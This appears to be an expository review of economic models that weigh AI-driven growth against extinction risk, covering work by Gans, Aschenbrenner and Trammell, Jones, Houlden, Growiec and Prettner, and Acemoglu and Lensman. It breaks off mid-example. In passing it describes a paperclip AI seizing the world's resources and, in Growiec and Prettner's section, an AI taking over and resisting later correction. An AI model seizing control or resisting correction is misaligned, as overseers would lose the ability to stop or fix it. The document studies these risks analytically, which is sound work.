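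The NBER held its first conference on the economics of AI in Toronto in September 2017 to set the profession's research agenda. Aghion and colleagues brought an early draft of their paper, which already discussed superintelligence as a question about growth. Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb edited the resulting volume, *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence: An Agenda*. Its chapters cover subjects such as productivity, jobs, inequality, privacy, trade and legal liability, and no chapter title refers to extinction or catastrophe. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz come closest to the subject in their chapter on income distribution. They end it by speculating that superhuman AI could push humanity into Malthusian poverty, which they treat as an extreme form of inequality.

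Gans went further in a paper outside the conference, *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), which the NBER issued in February 2018. The paper examines a thought experiment that Bostrom made famous, in which somebody gives a superintelligent AI the single goal of making paperclips and it acquires enough power to turn all the world's resources to that purpose. Gans modelled this as a struggle over resources, drawing on an earlier model of a "jungle" economy in which the strong take from the weak instead of trading with them.

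Gans's model allows the paperclip apocalypse under some conditions but also gives a reason it might not happen. To seize resources from humans, the paperclip AI needs capabilities for gaining power. If it can get those capabilities only by creating a more powerful AI, it faces the problem humans faced when they created it, since the new AI might take the resources for some other purpose. A paperclip AI that foresees this may prefer to stay weak and keep the resources it has. Gans presented the idea in *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?* (2017), on the blog Digitopoly, as a preliminary argument that might give "some comfort".

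This reassuring result depends on how AI systems improve themselves, as Gans acknowledges by limiting it to "certain architectures". A successor would not threaten an AI that could make itself more powerful without changing its goal, or one that had learned to control its successors. The argument also doesn't cover the case where humans build the more powerful AI themselves.

In his note, Gans asks whether an AI would choose to take over, but he doesn't assign a probability to that outcome or a price to preventing it. Few economists took it up. The economics database EconPapers lists three citations, and the note appeared in a journal, *AI & Society*, only in 2026.

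## 2019 to 2026: models in which growth itself creates and reduces extinction risk

Most growth theorists left out catastrophe, but Jones had already included mortality in a growth model. In *Life and Growth* (2016), researchers can invent things that raise consumption or things that save lives, and a society has to decide how to divide its researchers between the two as it gets richer. The division depends on risk aversion, γ.

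A year of life is worth u(c), and an extra unit of consumption is worth 1/c^γ. Dividing the first by the second, and then by c, gives the value of a year of life in years of consumption:

u(c) ÷ (c × 1/c^γ) = ū c^(γ−1) − 1/(γ−1)

When γ is above 1, the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, rises as a power of consumption. With γ = 2 and ū = 7, it equals 7c − 1, so a year of life is worth 6 years' consumption today (c = 1), 13 once consumption has doubled, and 69 once it has grown tenfold. Under log utility the value is 6 + log c, which rises from 6 today to only 6.7 when consumption doubles and 8.3 when it grows tenfold.

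A society with γ well above 1 therefore moves people from producing consumption goods to improving safety, and accepts slower growth. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls this a "pivot to safety". Jones's paper also contains a "Russian roulette" model, in which each new technology carries some chance of killing everyone. With γ above 1, the planner in that model eventually stops inventing, because more consumption is no longer worth the risk.

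### Aschenbrenner's hump

The life-saving goods in Jones's main model protect individuals from dying. Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, a draft written at Columbia University, adapted the model to threats against humanity as a whole. Consumption now creates the danger, and the danger depends on the total size of the economy, as climate change depends on total emissions and not on emissions per person. The hazard rate is

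δ = δ̄ × C^ε × H^(−β)

where C is total consumption, H is the total output of safety goods, such as locks on nuclear weapons, and δ̄ is a constant. (Here ε has nothing to do with substituting machines for workers.) A 1 percent rise in consumption raises the hazard by ε percent, and a 1 percent rise in safety lowers it by β percent. If both grow by 1 percent, the hazard changes by ε − β percent.

Aschenbrenner thinks ε is probably larger than β, which would mean that economic growth increases the danger unless a growing share of the economy goes to safety. His evidence is that the danger seems to have grown over the past century even though safety's share of spending seems to have risen too. This evidence is weak because he found no good data on safety spending.

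People in the model are workers or scientists, and each group divides between consumption and safety. For workers, the planner's rule is

workers in safety ÷ workers in consumption = βδṽ ÷ (1 − εδṽ)

where ṽ is the discounted value of future life, in years of current consumption. The top of the fraction is the benefit of slightly more safety. The bottom is the benefit of slightly more consumption, minus the danger it adds. Aschenbrenner's illustration sets ε at 0.4, β at 0.3, the hazard at 0.1 percent a year, ρ at 2 percent and the value of a year of life at four years' consumption. Leaving aside future growth in the value of life, ṽ is then about 190, δṽ is 0.19, and the rule puts about 6 percent of workers in safety. If δṽ later rises to 2, the share is 75 percent.

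At first the economy grows faster than its safety effort, and the hazard rises. As people get richer, ṽ rises and first workers, then scientists, move into safety. The hazard eventually falls. Aschenbrenner likens this rise and fall to the environmental Kuznets curve, the claim that pollution rises as a poor country develops and falls once people are rich enough to care more about clean air. Humanity may be in what Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", able to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on avoiding it.

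Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the hazards of all future years add up to a finite number. Whether they do depends on ε, β and γ:

| How strongly consumption raises risk | Safety's share fixed | Planner, γ at most 1 | Planner, γ above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than safety lowers it (ε < β) | Survival possible | Survival possible | Survival possible |
| Somewhat more (ε > β) | Catastrophe certain | Catastrophe certain | Survival possible |
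| Much more | Catastrophe certain | Catastrophe certain | Catastrophe certain |

The bottom row applies when (ε − β)/β exceeds the long-run growth in income per head produced by each 1 percent of population growth. In that case, safety could not improve fast enough to prevent catastrophe, even if nearly everyone worked on it. Aschenbrenner used a range of ½ to 2 for this growth effect. At ½, with ε at ¾, any β below ½ makes catastrophe certain. He called this case "surprisingly possible" but set it aside, partly because no policy could change the outcome. The 2019 abstract mentions the case, but the later abstract of *Existential risk and growth* on the Global Priorities Institute's website does not.

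### Does faster growth help?

In Aschenbrenner's simulation, with γ at 1.5, the hazard keeps rising for a long time, and humanity's chance of surviving from today onwards is 19.3 percent. He then raised population growth, which drives all growth in this model, from 1 to 2 percent a year for 30 years. The hazard rises faster at first, but people become rich sooner, so the shift to safety and the decline in risk also come sooner. The chance of survival rises to 20.8 percent.

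A temporary boom has the opposite effect. Aschenbrenner set population growth at 2 percent for 40 years and then at zero for 40, which leaves the population where it would have been anyway. The boom adds danger while it lasts but creates no permanent wealth, so the chance of survival falls by 0.17 percentage points. Even in the first case, somebody checking the data hundreds of years later would see faster growth alongside greater danger. Aschenbrenner concedes that the prediction is hard to test.

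Growth also raises concern for safety, an effect philosophers usually seek from greater patience, meaning a lower ρ. In the long run, if γ is 2, doubling consumption raises this concern as much as cutting ρ from 2 to 1 percent. If γ is 1.1, doubling consumption raises it only as much as cutting ρ from 2 to 1.87 percent.

The Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford centre for philosophers and economists, did much to bring these questions to the economics profession. Philip Trammell, an economist there, mentored Aschenbrenner on the draft, and the institute issued it as a working paper. Aschenbrenner also wrote a popular essay on the argument, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted in *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020). Trammell then became a co-author. In the 2024 version, he and Aschenbrenner thank Jones and Pete Klenow, another growth economist, for comments, along with people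 who attended the institute's workshops. They presented the paper in January 2025 at the main annual meeting of American economists, in a session on policy for transformative AI.

### State risk and transition risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, rebuilt the model. They dropped the scientists and the division of labour. Technology, A, now improves at a fixed rate, and the planner chooses only what fraction x of the possible consumption to allow. The rest goes on safety, or is simply forgone when the planner bans something dangerous:

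C = A × x and δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

The analysis begins with state risk, the danger society faces each year it spends at a given level of technology. This risk adds up over time, so moving through the same levels twice as fast halves the total. If technology stops advancing, society faces the same hazard every year until a catastrophe happens. Returning to the technology of 1924 would not help for long, because people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

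Survival is possible in this model only if γ is above 1. The planner balances the value of 1 percent more consumption, which is proportional to c^(1−γ), against the extra hazard multiplied by the value of civilisation. When γ is above 1, the value of civilisation approaches a ceiling while the value of another 1 percent of consumption keeps shrinking, so the hazard has to shrink too. Under log utility (γ = 1), the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow for the cumulative hazard to stay finite. When γ is below 1, catastrophe is certain, and faster growth can bring it forward.

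In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustration, α is 1, β is 2, γ is 1.5 and technology grows by 2 percent a year. The hazard is 0.1 percent today, starts to fall in about 25 years, and in the long run declines by 0.4 percent a year, while consumption grows by only 0.8 percent. The chance of survival is about 65 percent, compared with 19.3 percent in the 2019 simulation, which also began from a hazard of 0.1 percent. The difference comes from how high the hazard rises and how long it stays elevated, and they placed its peak where it would make a clear picture.

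Suppose technology now leaps ahead by ten years. Humanity skips the extinction risk of those years, which starts at 0.1 percent a year, grows by 2 percent annually, and totals 1.1 percent. The chance of survival rises by a factor of 1.011, or about 0.7 percentage points. This assumes the leap itself is harmless.

They also give a case in which faster growth makes catastrophe certain in the end, because safety improves on a fixed schedule however fast technology grows. The hazard is technology multiplied by a safety factor that falls as 1/(1+t)². If the hazard starts at 1 percent a year and technology grows as (1+t)^½, the hazards of all future years add up to 2 percent. If technology grows as (1+t)^1.5, the total grows without limit, and the chance of catastrophe is 46 percent within a thousand years and approaches 100 percent after that.

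The larger change was to add transition risk, the danger that comes from each advance. Gan, who later applied the distinction to rules for pacing AI, credits it to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's version, the yearly hazard is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ (zeta). Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ but halves the years needed for the same progress, so it multiplies the total hazard by 2^(ζ−1). With ζ at 1, as in Jones's Russian roulette model, speed doesn't change the total because humanity fires the same number of shots either way. With ζ at 1.5, doubling the speed raises the total by 41 percent.

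A planner who is already spending on safety can reverse that last result by tightening safety when progress speeds up. With β at 2 and γ at 1.5, a brief doubling of speed then cuts the risk from the advances made during it by about 38 percent. This depends on one safety measure covering many experiments at once, as monitoring waste water for new diseases does, unlike protective equipment for each laboratory. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider the effect of speed on transition risk ambiguous.

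Slowing down and stopping therefore have different effects. If all the danger comes from new advances, a permanent halt is the safest choice because the later experiments never happen, but a slowdown that only postpones them may not reduce the risk at all. If existing technology is dangerous too, a permanent halt makes catastrophe certain.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) put this balance at the centre of the December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, which they revised again in January 2026. They now look for the rate of growth that minimises total risk. In a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes, they explain that growth can be too fast for safety if transition risk rises more than in proportion to speed, but that any state risk, however small, keeps the safest rate above zero. A simple example has a state hazard of 0.04 percent a year and a transition hazard that quadruples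 when growth doubles:

| Growth of technology | Years to double it | State plus transition hazard, per year | Total hazard over the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 | 0.04% + 0.01% | 3.5% |
| 2% | 35 | 0.04% + 0.04% | 2.8% |
| 4% | 17.5 | 0.04% + 0.16% | 3.5% |

In this example, risk falls when growth slows from 4 percent to 2 percent, but rises if growth slows further to 1 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that the safest rate "may easily be high", but that depends on the relative size of two hazards that nobody has measured.

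### Why should the risk fall?

David Thorstad, a philosopher at the same Oxford institute, questioned whether risk would fall as the hump requires. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), he argued that a high estimate of existential risk tends to weaken the case for reducing it. If every century carries a 20 percent risk, humanity can expect four more centuries, and removing all of this century's risk raises that to five. If the risk is 1 percent, doing the same raises the expectation from 99 centuries to 100, so the gain is one century in both cases. Preventing a catastrophe now is worth an enormous amount only if the present is a "time of perils", after which the danger falls and stays low.

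Thorstad considered Aschenbrenner's model the best case for a time of perils but objected that it ties risk to consumption, according to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, a forum post on his argument. The most worrying risks plausibly come from the growth of technology. A society that consumed less but kept developing technology at the same pace might be no safer.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their 2024 model withstands this criticism, and the hazard in it does rise directly with technology. But they also assume that β is larger than α, so society can always offset the danger of a new technology by giving up no more than the extra consumption it makes possible. They acknowledge that without this assumption, catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to nothing. They have answered Thorstad's point about consumption, but they still assume that money can buy enough safety.

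In a criticism that a reader quoted in 2020 under the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that the model treats policy on existential risk as a single decision by the whole world, weighing consumption against danger. In reality, each government bears the full cost of its own safety measures while most of the benefit goes to other countries, and growing richer doesn't remove that problem.

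Aschenbrenner conceded in 2019 that the world was unlikely to spend the right amount on safety, but defended the planner as a rough guide to what institutions would aim for over centuries. Trammell and Aschenbrenner are more careful in their 2024 paper. They write that bad policy can reduce or even reverse the benefit of acceleration, and that slowing down lowers state risk only if the policy failure is severe and lasting. They cite Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argued in 2024 that policy is far from optimal. They also call for research on how badly governments regulate risky technologies, which is the evidence most needed to support their conclusion.

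The model may also apply only partly to AI. *AI acceleration*, in the newsletter Faster, Please!, took the 2024 paper as support for the view that "slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk of all". The paper encourages this reading by recommending speed to people who care about survival, but its main result is about accelerating all technology together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that holding back one dangerous technology while promoting its remedies may be safer than speeding up or slowing down all technology. They also say they have not made a case against regulating risky technologies, since growth in their model reduces risk largely by bringing strict regulation sooner.

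A commenter under *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suggested that rushing through the hump fails if the peak is high enough. That is wrong under pure state risk, because a higher peak is a stronger reason to spend less time near it. The commenter's worry is sound if the advance itself is dangerous, or if faster progress leaves safety research too little time, as in the case where technology outruns safety. Many fears about AI take one of these two forms.

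Wealth may also grow too slowly to improve safety much before AI becomes dangerous. Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, predicted in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that AI would probably match human abilities by the late 2020s. Five years of growth at 2 percent make people about 10 percent richer, and with γ at 1.5 that raises their concern for safety by roughly 5 percent. Growing wealth could have a large effect on safety over that period only if AI made people much richer before it became dangerous.

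## 2023 to 2025: weighing faster growth against extinction

Trammell and Aschenbrenner asked about technology in general, while Jones focused on AI in *The A.I. Dilemma*. He reasoned that the best and worst outcomes probably go together, because AI powerful enough to transform living standards is also more likely to be powerful enough to kill everyone. The planner therefore has to accept or refuse the growth and the risk together.

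### When to switch the AI off

In Jones's first model the planner makes one decision, which is how many years, T, to run the AI. While the AI runs, consumption grows at a rate g and the world faces an extinction hazard of δ a year. Then the planner switches it off for good, and consumption stays where it is. To keep the algebra short, Jones lets all the growth and all the danger arrive at once. With today's consumption set to 1, expected welfare is proportional to

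e^(−δT) × u(c), where c = e^(gT)

Running the AI for a little longer brings a further probability δ of losing everything, at an expected cost of δ × u(c). It also raises consumption by a fraction g, which is worth g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the value of an extra unit of consumption. The planner should continue until the cost equals the benefit, which happens when

u(c) ÷ (c × u′(c)) = g/δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, which Jones had already used in *Life and Growth*. Population size and the discount rate cancel out.

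Jones sets g at 10 percent and δ at 1 percent, so the planner should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. Today it is worth six. Under log utility the value is 6 + log c, so log c has to reach 4, which means consumption is 55 times today's level. That takes 40 years and carries a 33 percent chance of extinction. With γ = 2 the value is 7c − 1, which reaches ten when consumption has risen by 57 percent. That takes 4.5 years and carries a 4 percent chance of extinction. With γ = 3 the planner stops after 2.4 years, and the chance of extinction is 2 percent.

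Expected utility for different running times shows how differently the two planners see the same machine:

| Years of AI | Consumption, as a multiple of today's | Chance of extinction | Expected utility, γ = 1 | Expected utility, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.5 | 1.6 | 4% | 6.17 | 6.08 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 10% | 6.33 | 6.00 |
| 20 | 7.4 | 18% | 6.55 | 5.62 |
| 40 | 55 | 33% | 6.70 | 4.68 |
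| 60 | 403 | 45% | 6.59 | 3.84 |

With γ = 2, using AI for ten years is no better than not using it at all, and even the best choice improves welfare by little more than 1 percent. Under log utility, the planner could stop using AI after 20 years, cut the risk almost in half and still keep nearly four fifths of the gain.

Jones's tables skip from γ = 1 to γ = 2. At 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner treat as realistic, the rule gives eight years of AI and an 8 percent risk.

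The log result is also sensitive to δ. If δ is 2 percent rather than 1 percent, the ratio g/δ is five. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never switches the AI on, and the answer falls from 40 years to zero. Jones regards both values of δ as well within the range of uncertainty.

Making the AI safer doesn't necessarily make the planner's choice safer. At an extinction hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the log planner runs the AI for 940 years and accepts a 61 percent chance of extinction in return for consumption more than 10^40 times today's. The planner with γ = 2 runs it for 27 years and accepts a 2.6 percent chance. The log planner's result depends on an unrealistic assumption of limitless growth, but it follows from the same formula as the one-in-three gamble.

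Doubling both g and δ leaves their ratio unchanged, so the planner stops at the same level of consumption in half the time, having taken the same total risk. A faster AI that is dangerous in proportion to its speed is therefore neither better nor worse in this model, as with Trammell and Aschenbrenner's transition risk when ζ is 1.

People also differ in how much they have to gain. With γ = 2, somebody who consumes twice the American average values a year of life at 13 years of consumption and would refuse to run the AI. Somebody who consumes half the average would run it for 11 years and accept an 11 percent risk of extinction. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones suggests that poor countries may be more willing than rich ones to take the gamble. He also worries that the entrepreneurs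 who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. Because those entrepreneurs are rich, the model implies that they would be keen to take the gamble only if their γ were unusually low.

### Infinite wealth and longer lives

Jones's second model offers the planner a permanent choice. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year forever. With AI it grows by 10 percent or becomes infinite at once, but adopting AI carries a single, immediate chance of killing everyone. The planner adopts AI if that chance is below a cutoff:

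cutoff = 1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with AI)

The calculation discounts future years for pure time preference and ordinary mortality. Jones subtracts the birth rate from pure time preference to get a rate of 1 percent a year. Mortality is also 1 percent a year, which corresponds to a life expectancy of 100 years. At the combined rate of 2 percent, a constant level of welfare has a present value equal to 50 years of that welfare.

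With γ = 2, utility can never exceed 7, so no future can be worth more than 7 × 50 = 350. A future with ordinary growth is already worth 325, because people get steadily richer without AI. Growth of 10 percent raises this to about 342, and infinite consumption raises it to 350. The planner should therefore accept at most a 4.9 percent risk of extinction for 10 percent growth, and at most 7.1 percent for infinite consumption.

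Jones then supposes that AI also cures diseases and halves ordinary mortality, so that people live for 200 years on average. The cutoffs rise steeply:

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

Longer lives matter so much because they add years, whereas wealth only improves years that people would have had anyway. With bounded utility, more wealth can hardly improve a rich person's year, but a second year is worth as much as the first. Extinction takes years away, so the planner can subtract those losses directly from the years that longer lives add. In the first model, a person who faces extinction at rate δ and ordinary death at rate m survives T years with probability e^(−(δ+m)T). Only the sum of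 the two rates matters to that person, whether the cause of death is cancer or AI.

A simple calculation gives most of the result. Halving mortality lowers the total discount from 2 to 1.5 percent, which raises the expected future from 50 discounted years to about 67. A 25 percent risk of extinction would bring it back to 50, so a planner would accept a risk of up to 25 percent even if AI added nothing to consumption.

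This comparison assumes that medicine without advanced AI never lowers mortality. If it also halved mortality, but 50 years from now, the cutoff from longer lives alone would fall from 25 to 16 percent. If it took 20 years, the cutoff would be 8 percent. A planner who expects good progress from ordinary research, or from narrower and safer AI, has much less reason to gamble.

A lower discount rate reduces the extinction risk a planner would accept if AI only makes people richer, but raises it if AI also halves mortality. When Jones lowers time preference net of births to −0.45 percent, the cutoff for infinite wealth with γ = 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI also halves mortality, the cutoff rises from 30 to 91 percent, because the future is then worth 2,000 discounted years with AI and only 182 without it.

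Part of that 91 percent comes from population growth. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. To show that this assumption is unimportant, he gives another example in which a fixed number of people are born each year, nobody discounts the future, and AI doubles the length of life. The planner in that example still accepts a large risk of extinction, but at most 50 percent.

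The blogger harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, let AI raise population growth directly, reasoning that a technology able to double lifespans could surely affect births too. The acceptable risk then rises linearly with population growth. If AI raises that growth from 1 to 2 percent a year, the planner accepts a 52 percent chance of extinction. In another version, where each additional person adds less to welfare than the one before, the planner accepts 8 percent. Jones's planner already treats a larger population as better in itself, which is a position in population ethics.

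harsimony also warns that a planner who keeps accepting such gambles will eventually lose. That is right if each gamble offers still faster population growth. Mortality has a floor, however. A first halving justifies a 25 percent risk, a second justifies 17 percent and a third 10 percent. Abolishing ordinary death altogether could never justify more than 50 percent in total, on Jones's original discount rate.

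### Houlden: other growth, and time for safety work

The one-in-three gamble in Jones's first model depends on the assumption that only AI can make people richer. Tom Houlden (2024) dropped this assumption in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, an Effective Altruism Forum post named after Jones's paper. He let consumption grow by 2 percent a year whenever the AI is off, and he also spread the danger over time. With γ at 1.01, 10 percent growth and a 1 percent hazard, the planner now runs the AI for 15 years instead of 37.

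Two changes shorten the run. AI now adds only 8 percentage points of growth, and extinction would destroy a future that was going to get richer anyway. Under log utility, the planner stops when

6 + log c + 0.02/ρ = 8

If ρ is 5 percent, this gives 16 years. If ρ is 1 percent or less, the left side is already at least 8 today, and the planner never switches the AI on. With γ = 2, the planner refuses at any discount rate below 7 percent. So even the log planner, whose willingness to accept risk produced the paper's most striking result, refuses this AI if the planner is patient and ordinary growth continues.

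Houlden then tested a six-month pause before deployment. He assumed that AI would bring 30 percent growth and that safety work during the pause would cut its hazard from 1 percent a year to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The pause's effect on the value of the future ranged from a loss of about 0.4 percent to a gain of 3.27 percent. It was beneficial only when γ was low and either the discount rate was low or the pause achieved the larger cut in risk. In the other cases, delaying faster growth lost more value than the reduction in risk added.

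He also let the planner choose the length of the pause, with the hazard falling by about a tenth for each year of waiting. The best pauses included one of five years, which cut the hazard to 0.6 percent, and one of 13 years, which cut it to 0.27 percent. In the original results, a planner with high γ did not pause.

Houlden corrected those results in August 2025. The original program had stopped at choices that were better than nearby alternatives but not the best overall. In the corrected results, pauses are worthwhile where the first version had shown none, so the original table is not evidence that cautious planners should skip the pause.

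All the pause results also depend on an assumed rate of progress in safety. Houlden points out that waiting alone is unlikely to make AI safer, so somebody has to invest in safety research while the AI is off. The model leaves out the cost of that investment.

### Growiec and Prettner's limits

In Jones's second model, extinction happens on the day of adoption or not at all. Growiec and Prettner allow it to come later. They describe the future as four questions in sequence, each with its own probability:

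- p₁: does transformative AI arrive?
- p₂: does it take over, so that it makes the important decisions and people can't intervene?
- p₃: are its goals misaligned, meaning incompatible with human flourishing?
- p₄: if its goals are good at first, does it resist later correction?

An AI that accepts correction is called corrigible. Doom follows from bad goals at the start or from good goals that go wrong and stay wrong:

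p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four probabilities are one half, p(doom) is 19 percent. It is about the same if transformative AI is certain but has only a 30 percent chance of taking over, with p₃ at 30 percent and p₄ at 50 percent. The potential benefits differ, though, because transformative AI is twice as likely in the second case, where the most likely outcome is that people keep control and growth rises moderately.

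Growiec and Prettner argue that explosive growth requires an AI takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. They describe several ways a takeover could end badly. An AI might maximise a measure of consumption that leaves out something people need, such as fresh water. It might keep growing the economy while side effects build up, or stop working after people have forgotten how to live without it.

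They compare a world without a takeover, growing at 1.75 percent a year, with AI worlds growing at between 5 and 40 percent. They try values of γ from 0.7 to 2 and discount rates from 0.2 to 5 percent. In their main case γ is 1.5, the discount rate is 3 percent and AI brings 30 percent growth. The planner then accepts at most a 0.28 percent risk of immediate extinction. (One passage in the paper gives 0.0028 percent, but the table and the closing discussion both support 0.28.) Under log utility the limit is 45 percent. With γ at 0.7 the planner accepts any risk short of certainty.

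Delay makes extinction much more acceptable to this planner, who would adopt AI even if it were certain to kill everyone, as long as extinction came at least 196 years later. At a discount rate of 3 percent, welfare after that date carries only 0.28 percent of the weight of the whole future, so losing it is as bad as a 0.28 percent chance of losing everything now. If the hazard instead keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner with γ at 1.5 never adopts AI.

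These limits are far stricter than Jones's, and the reason is how each paper values life today. Jones fixes the value of a year of life at six years of consumption, whatever γ is. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at subsistence and measure consumption as a multiple of that level. Their published figures fit a starting value of 47,000, which looks like annual consumption in dollars, with subsistence at one dollar a year. The choice makes life enormously valuable when γ is above 1. Repeating their calculation with Jones's value of life gives very different limits:

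| γ | Value of a year of life implied by their figures | Their limit on risk | Limit if a year of life is worth six years of consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 years of consumption | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | about 430 years | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | about 47,000 years | 0.001% | 8% |

The planner still becomes more cautious as γ rises, as Growiec and Prettner conclude. But their claim that a realistic planner would tolerate almost no risk depends on a value of life many times higher than the one Jones infers from people's choices. With Jones's value, the planner would also accept certain extinction as early as about 63 years after the takeover, instead of 196.

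Growiec and Prettner also calculate what the planner would pay for safety, using log utility to keep the estimates low. To remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever. This result hardly depends on the value assigned to life, since the planner would still give up 80 percent with Jones's figure. Growiec and Prettner compare these sacrifices with the tiny share of income that the world spends on AI safety and call the shortfall "colossal".

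The comparison exaggerates the sacrifice people would have to make today. The planner's economy grows by 30 percent a year after the takeover, so losing seven eighths of consumption sets people back by only about seven years. The comparison also assumes that the planner can buy complete safety, and nobody knows whether any amount of money can achieve that. A spending decision depends on how much each extra dollar lowers the risk, which Jones included in his 2025 paper on safety spending.

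### A switch, a known risk and one parameter

Jones's first planner can stop the AI after 4.5 years, keep everything it has produced and face no further danger. But if the danger is an AI takeover, the planner may no longer be able to stop the AI when they want to. Growiec and Prettner assume the planner cannot, and treat a takeover as irreversible.

These models assume that a world without AI faces no risk beyond ordinary deaths, so they leave out the state risk that Trammell and Aschenbrenner emphasise. If the world faced a 0.1 percent yearly risk of extinction from other causes and AI would remove it, the cutoff in Jones's second model, with γ = 2 and 10 percent growth, would rise from 4.9 to 9.6 percent. AI could instead make those other dangers worse, for instance by helping somebody design a pathogen. Growiec and Prettner mention both possibilities and consider the risk from AI itself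 much larger.

Jones's planner also knows the hazard exactly. If the planner instead thinks 1 and 2 percent a year are equally likely, the best choice under log utility is to run the AI for about seven and a half years and accept an 11 percent chance of extinction. This is far from the best choice when the hazard is known, which is 40 years at 1 percent and zero at 2 percent. The model also keeps the hazard constant as the AI improves, although a system is unlikely to pose the same danger in its fortieth year of rapid progress as in its first. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait while safety research lowers the risk, and says that calculations like his apply once no further reduction is possible.

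The parameter γ may be the hardest to defend. Economists mostly estimate it from ordinary choices about work, saving and moderate financial risks, but in these models it also determines how much limitless wealth is worth compared with the survival of humanity. Growiec and Prettner call this use "uncharted territory". They point out that a person's wish for steady consumption over a lifetime may reveal little about how humanity should treat a risk of extinction, and they suggest a more general utility function that would separate attitudes to time from attitudes to risk. They also cite Robson and Samuelson, who argue that evolution should favour more aversion to a danger that strikes everyone together than to an equal danger that strikes individuals separately, because families and populations can recover from scattered deaths.

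Using one value of γ at every income creates a more basic problem. With γ = 2 and Jones's value of life, utility is negative for anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. Jones puts living standards in the least developed countries at about a fiftieth of the American level, so the formula implies that people there would be better off dead. A single curve can avoid this implication and still match a value of six years of consumption for an American year of life only if γ is no more than about 1.2. At 1.2, Jones's first planner runs the AI for 15 years and accepts a 14 percent risk.

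That shows that γ = 2 can't be right across the whole range of incomes people already live on, which weakens the case for extending it to incomes nobody has reached. It doesn't show that the true figure is 1.2, because the curve might bend more sharply at high incomes than at low ones, and the decision about AI depends only on the part above today's consumption.

The upper bound on utility may also rise. Houlden cites Trammell's point that no fortune a thousand years ago could have bought some of the medicines and devices available today. If AI invents better goods as well as producing more of the existing ones, the best possible life improves. In the simplest gamble, where people either keep today's living standard or risk extinction for limitless wealth, raising the maximum utility from 7 to 8 would raise the acceptable risk of extinction from 14 to 25 percent.

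## 2021 to 2026: adopting a technology while its harms are still unknown

Jones's planner knows how dangerous AI is and only has to decide whether the growth is worth the risk. In a second family of models, nobody knows whether the technology is dangerous. The planner can wait for evidence or gather it by using the technology, and the models differ mainly in which of these works.

These models grew out of worries about harms much smaller than extinction. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu described such harms in his essay *Harms of AI* (2021), which did not analyse extinction. He feared that companies would use personal data to manipulate customers and weaken competition, that employers would automate jobs without becoming much more productive, and that AI would damage democratic debate. He blamed the way companies and governments were using the technology, and thought regulation could redirect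 it.

### Waiting for news

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) opens with the fear that AI poses an existential risk comparable to nuclear war. But the disaster in its model is a loss of output that people survive, and its examples are disinformation, mass unemployment and cyberattacks.

The model economy has many sectors, and each can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. With probability μ (mu), the new technology will turn out to be harmful. In that case a disaster arrives at random, at a rate of λ (lambda) a year, and damages every sector using the technology in proportion to how capable the technology has become. The planner then wants to switch back, but each sector has a probability η (eta) of being unable to. Schools, for instance, may be unable to give up language models even after it becomes clear that students learn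 less with them.

As long as no disaster happens, the planner becomes more confident that none is coming:

change in μ per year = −λ × μ × (1 − μ)

Acemoglu and Lensman start μ at 20 percent. They took a median expert estimate of existential risk, about 10 percent, and doubled it to allow for lesser harms. With λ at 5 percent a year, μ falls to 8 percent after 20 quiet years and to 3 percent after 40. A sector should switch once

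extra output now > μ × λ × η × (loss from being stuck with a harmful technology)

The right side shrinks as μ falls, so sectors switch one after another, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage. Adoption is slow at first and speeds up once the planner is fairly sure the technology is safe.

A two-period example shows the trade-off. Using a new technology everywhere is worth 1 in each period. The technology has a 20 percent chance of being harmful, and people learn between the periods whether it is. A harmful technology does damage of 7 in the second period, which is a net loss of 6 after counting its benefit. Half the sectors that adopt early can never stop using it. Payoffs in the two periods count equally.

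- Adopting everywhere at once is worth 1 + 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × ½ × 6 = 1.2.
- Waiting a period is worth 0.8 × 1 = 0.8.

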